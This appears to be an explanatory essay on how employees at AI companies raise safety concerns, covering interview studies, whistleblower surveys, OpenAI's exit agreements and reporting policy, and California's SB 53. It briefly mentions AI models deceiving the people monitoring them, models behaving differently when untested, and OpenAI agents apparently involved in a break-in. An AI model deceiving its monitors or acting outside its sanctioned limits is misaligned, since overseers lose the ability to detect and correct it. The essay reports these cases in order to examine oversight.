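Widder and colleagues looked for participants on Twitter, on message boards, in channels about software ethics, at a developer meetup and on the blog of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. On that blog, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022) advised engineers with unmet concerns to find other jobs, and a link to the survey appeared below the essay. People who followed that link had probably thought about ethics more than most, and had just read an argument for quitting. Widder and colleagues say their results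 can't show how common any concern is.

The study is better evidence about why some concerns succeed. It sorts them by how much of the company's business they call into question.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error affecting a simulation of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding of map coordinates that could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client said she didn't care, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer, who quit |
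| A whole product | A model for finding customers likely to take on debts they couldn't afford | The engineer left and thought the project would probably fail without him |
| The company's whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it, because he would be asking the founders to close the company |

The same engineer reported the first two problems, so his willingness to speak up can't explain the different results. Crane accidents had been in the news, and his colleagues were anxious to get the simulation right. But the insurance client had nothing to gain from his fix, flagging doubtful cases for another check. The difference supports the expectation that companies welcome warnings about faults that could embarrass them and resist warnings about harm to other people.

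The interviews also give an example of why workers fear blacklisting. When one person who worked on software for aid organizations raised an ethical concern, a director told him that "the aid sector is small" and that his career in it was more or less over. Others mentioned debts, dependents and work visas. An immigrant who loses a job may have only a short time to find another before having to leave the country, which raises *C*, the personal cost of speaking, even if the manager is kind.

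Some respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One interviewee said that working remotely made it easier to escalate concerns because he cared less about his manager's opinion. These accounts fit the finding that close friendships can make people in competitive workplaces speak up less.

Some engineers acted without warning anyone. One deliberately built a poor version of a tool for getting past spam filters. Another only pretended to complete a task. In a safety-critical project, this could be worse than doing the work and keeping quiet, since managers would think they had a working system and would never learn why someone had objected.

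Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a large technology company at the time, and he didn't describe any concerns there. The most common concerns in the survey were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. A researcher who worries that a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it has to explain a less familiar problem, though she may also be harder to replace.

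### Ethics staff and product launches

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people closer to frontier AI developers. Most had worked on AI ethics inside technology companies, so raising problems was part of their job. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most tightly controlled workplaces may be missing from the sample.

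Interviewees mostly described their colleagues as agreeable, but they ran into difficulty when a recommendation threatened a launch. "They might be like, 'We don't have time for this,'" said Sam (all the names are pseudonyms), who attributed this to pressure to get the product out rather than hostility. Morgan, a former engineer, said that no vice president wanted to support a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after training a model, when any large change would cause a delay. Several interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

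The ethics staff bore the burden of proof, as the engineers at Thiokol had. James, an intern at a company that made money from users' attention, had to look for evidence that slowing down harmful activity would cost the company less than allowing it. The company's data systems weren't well suited to finding such evidence, and he didn't recall seeing any that was strong enough while he was there. Without it, the company kept trying to get more of its users' attention.

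When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring whether a model treated groups of people fairly, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody had an answer. A nuclear plant can set limits before a test, but an AI team can do the same only after someone decides what score is acceptable.

Frequent reorganizations made it easier for concerns to get lost. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. If an engineer spends weeks persuading a manager that a problem is real and the manager then moves to another team, the engineer has to start again with someone who has never heard of it.

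Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realized that if a problem appeared just before or after a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought the people companies asked to recommend canceling launches weren't senior enough to make such decisions. Giving someone the job of finding problems doesn't make reporting them less risky if that person has no authority.

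Interviewees from marginalized backgrounds described greater pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman, felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening, but also had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who didn't work on ethics, who said problems rarely surfaced at his well-managed company. Academics had publicly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias several times. Of six product managers at large companies who answered a separate inquiry, only one had heard of an ethics team at their own company. Some managers may never receive a warning because they don't know who would give it.

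Kate, an ethics worker, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study worried that a tool for identifying faces could lead to surveillance. He told managers the team was too small to build it, and they switched to a less ambitious tool. Both approaches can work, but the managers never hear the real objection. If the team later hires more people, it will have no record of why it shouldn't go back to the original plan.

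### Asking staff at frontier developers

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report commissioned by the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts. They included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One person privately blamed their lab's lax approach to safety on a desire not to slow down. Another said their lab couldn't adequately contain the kind of system it expected to build soon.

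The report didn't name these people or their employers, so nobody could check whether a company had fixed the problems. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the project had become a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. Its sources were therefore worried people, and the report can't show how many of their colleagues agreed. Many of these sources expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public, which would lower *p*, the chance of changing anything, for all their later warnings.

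The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has since tried to ask such people more systematically. It designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover four topics:

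- what people know about concerns that someone could raise;
- what stops them from speaking up;
- how companies evaluate concerns;
- which channels people can use.

Every question is optional, including which company a person works for. AIWI says it won't rank companies, so nobody has a reason to make their employer look better or worse. But if many people leave out their employer, AIWI won't be able to tell whether one company accounts for most of the reported problems.

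An anonymous survey on the open internet could attract pranksters, activists and people who want to work at OpenAI. To screen them out, AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is answering, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the pages, asks about trivial details that only insiders should know, and removes contradictory answers afterward. These checks should catch careless impostors, but a former employee with a grudge could probably pass them.

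The checks also conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it records timings but not identities. The most frightened employees, whose answers matter most, are also the most likely to notice the contradiction and close the page.

AIWI also campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and it lists a Coventry scholar among the campaign's partners. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI's lobbying in public and in private. People who have had a bad experience may be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions, though the campaigning doesn't make the questions themselves unfair. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

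### A survey that could count the silence

A better survey would start with a list of everyone who trains, tests or releases models at a company. An outside body, such as a university, would send each person a single-use link and keep the answers from the employer. It would know how many people hadn't replied. Suppose the list has 400 names, and 30% of those who answer say they withheld a serious concern in the past month.

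| People who answer | People who say they withheld a concern | Possible range for all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 36 | 9% to 79% |
| 300 | 90 | 23% to 48% |
| 380 | 114 | 29% to 34% |

The low end assumes that none of the people who ignored the survey had withheld a concern, and the high end assumes that all of them had. If the survey were shared through an open link, the researchers might not know that the company had 400 eligible people.

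The questions should follow particular concerns over a short period, because people forget, and because "have you ever" catches nearly everyone.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many concerns about a model's safety did you have in the past month? | It gives a total to compare with the number raised |
| How many did you tell to someone who could change or stop the work? | It leaves out remarks to colleagues who couldn't act |
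| What happened to the most serious one you raised? | A polite reply and a delayed launch are very different results |
| Why did you keep the most serious of the others to yourself? | The answers should include fear, futility, doubt about the evidence, the harm of a delay and the belief that someone else would report it |
| How likely is the next release to cause serious harm? | Falling answers without new evidence could reveal normalization of deviance |

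Some of the wording for a survey on raising safety concerns already exists. The *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) has one item on whether people can effectively voice their views on ethics and another on whether institutions would properly address their reports. But both items are about computing in general. An employee may trust the profession and still distrust her vice president, so the survey should name the people who would receive her report.

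A survey should also ask what employees had been able to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's promise that employees can request a summary of a model's test results. If hardly anyone has requested one, a low number of reported concerns is weak evidence that the model is safe.

The timing of a survey matters as much as its wording. The researchers could survey the same people in a quiet month, shortly before a launch and again afterward. With 300 people, they might get the following results (the numbers are invented).

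| | Quiet month | Month before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns held | 200 | 320 |
| Concerns raised with someone who could act | 140 | 160 |
| Concerns withheld | 60 | 160 |
| Concerns that got an answer | 112 | 80 |
| Concerns that changed something | 42 | 16 |

A company that counted only reports would see them rise from 140 to 160 and might take this as an improvement. The survey would show that the share of concerns people withheld had risen from 30% to 50%, and that the chance of a report changing something had fallen from 30% to 10%.

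Even this wouldn't prove that competition was responsible, since any launch brings deadlines. The researchers would need to compare launches that a company rushed because of a rival with launches that it didn't. One company may not have enough of either kind, so several would have to take part and use the same questions.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor their answers when everyone gains from a release or a rise in the company's value, or when they fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. It recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear explanations of what people may share. Before a survey opens, a company could state in writing that its confidentiality rules don't forbid answering.

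Small teams need more protection, because a detailed answer can identify someone. Statisticians partly solve this by having each person privately flip a coin before saying whether they have withheld a concern. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't show whether that person withheld a concern. If 65% of people say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coins. The other 15 come from the half of the group who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff have withheld a concern. The coin flips also make the estimate less precise. With 400 answers, the margin of error rises from about 4.5 percentage points to about 9.

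The researchers should also keep contacting people who leave the company between rounds. If those with the most serious unspoken concerns quit before the launch, the later results will look better only because those people are no longer in the sample.

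## Exit agreements, reporting channels and whistleblower law

An exit agreement can keep people who leave an AI company from describing what they saw there. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the shares he risked at nearly $2 million.

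Resigning normally lowers *C*, what a person stands to lose by speaking, because a company can't dismiss someone who has already left. OpenAI's exit terms kept *C* high for life by putting former employees' vested shares at risk. Those with the most shares to lose had probably also worked there longest and seen the most.

OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It told former employees that it would not take their vested shares, and it released them from their promise not to criticize the company unless the company had made the same promise to them. It also dropped the promise from its standard exit papers. It kept its confidentiality rules, so the former employees it released could criticize OpenAI but still couldn't reveal trade secrets to support their criticism.

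### A right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers objected that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they couldn't speak openly about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks the signers feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to:

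1. stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop using vested pay to punish it;
2. provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise;
3. let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

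The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other ways of raising a concern had failed. If she is wrong, she may reveal a valuable secret to a rival or help an attacker. But if the company refuses the request, it can hear her concern, do nothing and still expect her to keep the details confidential.

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative began campaigning for companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how well their systems work. Of the six companies it was asking, only OpenAI had published a policy, and none had published such figures. One insider had told the campaigners that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected to face subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. A published policy would let the first insider read the procedures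 without asking anyone, but it probably wouldn't help someone who fears subtle consequences for using them.

### OpenAI's reporting channel

OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version of its Raising Concerns Policy that January.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may report? | Employees |
| About what? | Issues including AI safety, applicable laws and company policies |
| To whom inside the company? | A manager, HR, Compliance, Legal, or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour |
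| To whom outside it? | Government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office |
| What does the policy forbid? | Harassing or retaliating against people who raise issues |
| What remains off limits? | Revealing trade secrets, except in a legally protected disclosure |

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before its exit terms became public. For a while, employees could report concerns anonymously but risked losing their shares if they left without promising not to criticize the company. The existence of a hotline is therefore weak evidence of how a company treats its critics.

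According to the announcement, the Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. OpenAI did not name anyone who must respond to a concern about a dangerous model that breaks no law or policy, and it did not mention outside evaluators among the people employees may tell. An employee who wants to report that a model hid its reasoning in a test may not know whether she is describing a danger, a trade secret or both.

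### Comparing what developers promise

Because so few policies are public, the companies' safety frameworks are the easiest documents to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them, including the one that got 25% for speak-up culture. For the governance criteria, one researcher gave each framework initial scores from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed them. A score of 25% meant that the company had partly addressed a subject but given few details. Firm commitments, such as "we will", scored higher than tentative wording, such as "we may consider".

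The governance score covered risk culture, auditing, board oversight and similar matters. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive dedicated to managing risk. At most of the other companies, an employee who noticed a danger could not learn from the framework which executive was responsible for managing it.

These scores measure only what companies promised in their frameworks, not how they treat their staff. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is a separate document, so even an excellent policy might not have raised OpenAI's score. A company could also score well and then break its promises.

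### What California protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model that large in January 2026, and only OpenAI also exceeded the revenue threshold. Newer models have probably brought more companies under the law.

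SB 53 gives the most protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. Contractors get much less protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill.

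| Who reports | What she reasonably believes | Does California law protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | The company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Any employee | The company has broken SB 53 or another law | Yes |
| Employee who isn't covered | There is a catastrophic risk, but the company has broken no law | No |
| Contractor | Either | Probably not |

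A *catastrophic risk* must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. LawAI notes that the risk doesn't count if a criminal directs the model to carry out the cyberattack, however large the damage.

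SB 53's test is hard for a researcher to apply. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no minimum probability. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will cause an incident that injures 10,000 people, she can't be sure that 1% is enough. New York protects employees who report a danger to even one person.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California that August to strengthen it.

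One argument for protecting only a small group is that, as LawAI points out, people responsible for handling safety incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. But other people notice dangers too, as Ed Pierson did while managing production at Boeing, and someone with a similar job at an AI company might not be a covered employee. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, one critic said legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats.

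Employees who aren't covered can still report that the company has broken SB 53, and the largest developers break it if they don't follow their own safety frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before every release, any employee can report that it skipped the test. But a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly violate its framework by not pausing, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found such wording common for important steps. SB 53 may encourage this vagueness, since failing to follow a framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation.

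### The anonymous channel

The largest developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Anyone who files a report must get monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. The monthly updates address a weakness at Boeing, which often failed to tell people what had happened to their reports.

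SB 53's reporting channel is anonymous, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company to find out who made a report, and that this may be easy if only a few people can use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. If she is sincere but her evidence is weak, and the company identifies her and retaliates, she may have no claim under SB 53.

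SB 53 doesn't require an outside body to check whether employees trust a company's internal reporting channel, as Millstone's overseer did for the plant's employee concerns program. From 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, without identifying anyone. The public will then have a count of reports made to the state, but not of those made only inside companies.

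### A researcher emails an evaluator

Suppose a researcher at a large AI developer in California tests whether its models deceive the people monitoring them and finds signs that a model due for release does. She emails the result to someone at a private nonprofit that evaluates the company's models, and the company dismisses her for sending it. SB 53, as enacted, seems to apply as follows.

| Question | Answer |
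|---|---|
| Does SB 53 apply to her employer? | Yes, if it has trained a large enough model |
| Is she a covered employee? | Probably, because she assesses a risk that SB 53 lists: a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely |
| Does her concern qualify? | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic, or that the company has violated SB 53's safety rules |
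| May she tell this evaluator? | SB 53 doesn't protect her if she does |

She would be protected for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not for telling a private evaluator. California's general whistleblower law wouldn't protect her for that either, because it covers only reports to public bodies and to people with authority inside the company.

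SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to outside evaluators, even when their company works with those evaluators. The law requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how much the evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It does not protect the evaluators either, so the nonprofit could lose its access to the company's models if it took her result to the attorney general.

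She might have defenses outside SB 53. If her job included sending results to the evaluator, or her manager had approved the email, she could argue that she had followed the company's rules. That argument would depend on her contract and the company's policies.

Suppose she had also told her manager about the result a week earlier. If she had reasonable cause for her concern, SB 53 protects that conversation. In court, she would first have to show that retaliation for the conversation more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason, and it would cite the email. The court would have to decide whether the company would have dismissed her over the email even if she had never raised the concern with her manager.

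At that stage the burden of proof is on the company, which helps her because the company holds most of the records. She can also ask the court for temporary relief while the case continues, and the court must consider whether her treatment would discourage other employees from using their rights. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent than the separate state penalty for retaliation, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

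The law therefore protects her if she sends the result to the attorney general, whose office may struggle to interpret it. LawAI says the office needs access to specialist expertise and has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The evaluator might understand the result within an hour, but she could lose her job for sharing it with them. The Right to Warn signers asked for a way to report concerns to an independent expert organization, but SB 53 doesn't provide one.

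Companies can reasonably object to protecting every such email, because a private evaluator may also work for a rival, and its staff may later join one. California could address much of this objection by naming approved evaluators and making them legally responsible for keeping secrets.

The question will probably come up more often. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that AI companies committed to working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator in the White House accord of September 2026. Two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in the dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

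### European and federal law

The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. LawAI says it also covers family members, who may need protection in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive can protect people who go public, for example if they have already reported a breach to the authorities without result. But it only covers reports of breaches, so, like most American law, it doesn't protect people who report a danger that breaks no rule.

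In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. By June 2026 it was still in the first Senate committee to receive it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025). Under the bill, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice the pay they had lost.

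That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The amendment also covered contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, still described all of these as proposals.

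Grassley's bill would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. The danger wouldn't have to meet a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Courts have experience with the "substantial and specific" standard because federal law has long used it for government employees. The researcher could therefore show much more easily that her concern qualified, but the bill probably wouldn't protect her email, because a private evaluator isn't among the recipients Legisletter lists.

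SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law with weaker protections could leave Californian employees less protected than they are now.

### When the warning has already arrived

Better channels and laws lower *C*, but do much less to raise *p*, the chance that speaking up will change anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman in October 2026. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the releases. If that account is right, the employees could reach the right people without a hotline or a lawyer, but still needed the executives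 to slow the tests down or improve the monitoring.

The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. That promise could cover people SB 53 leaves out, but it wouldn't require anyone to act on the information.

Whistleblower law also doesn't cover many serious concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. California law would probably have protected her objection only if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law.

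An employee has little reason to report a concern if she sees almost no chance of changing the release, even if the law fully protects her. A rule requiring the company to resolve her concern before the release would give her more reason to report it.

SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors could raise that chance a little, because more people would know that a concern was unanswered. But both are slow compared with a launch schedule. An engineer who reports a concern two days before a release might get her first update four weeks after the release, and the directors might not see her report for another two months.
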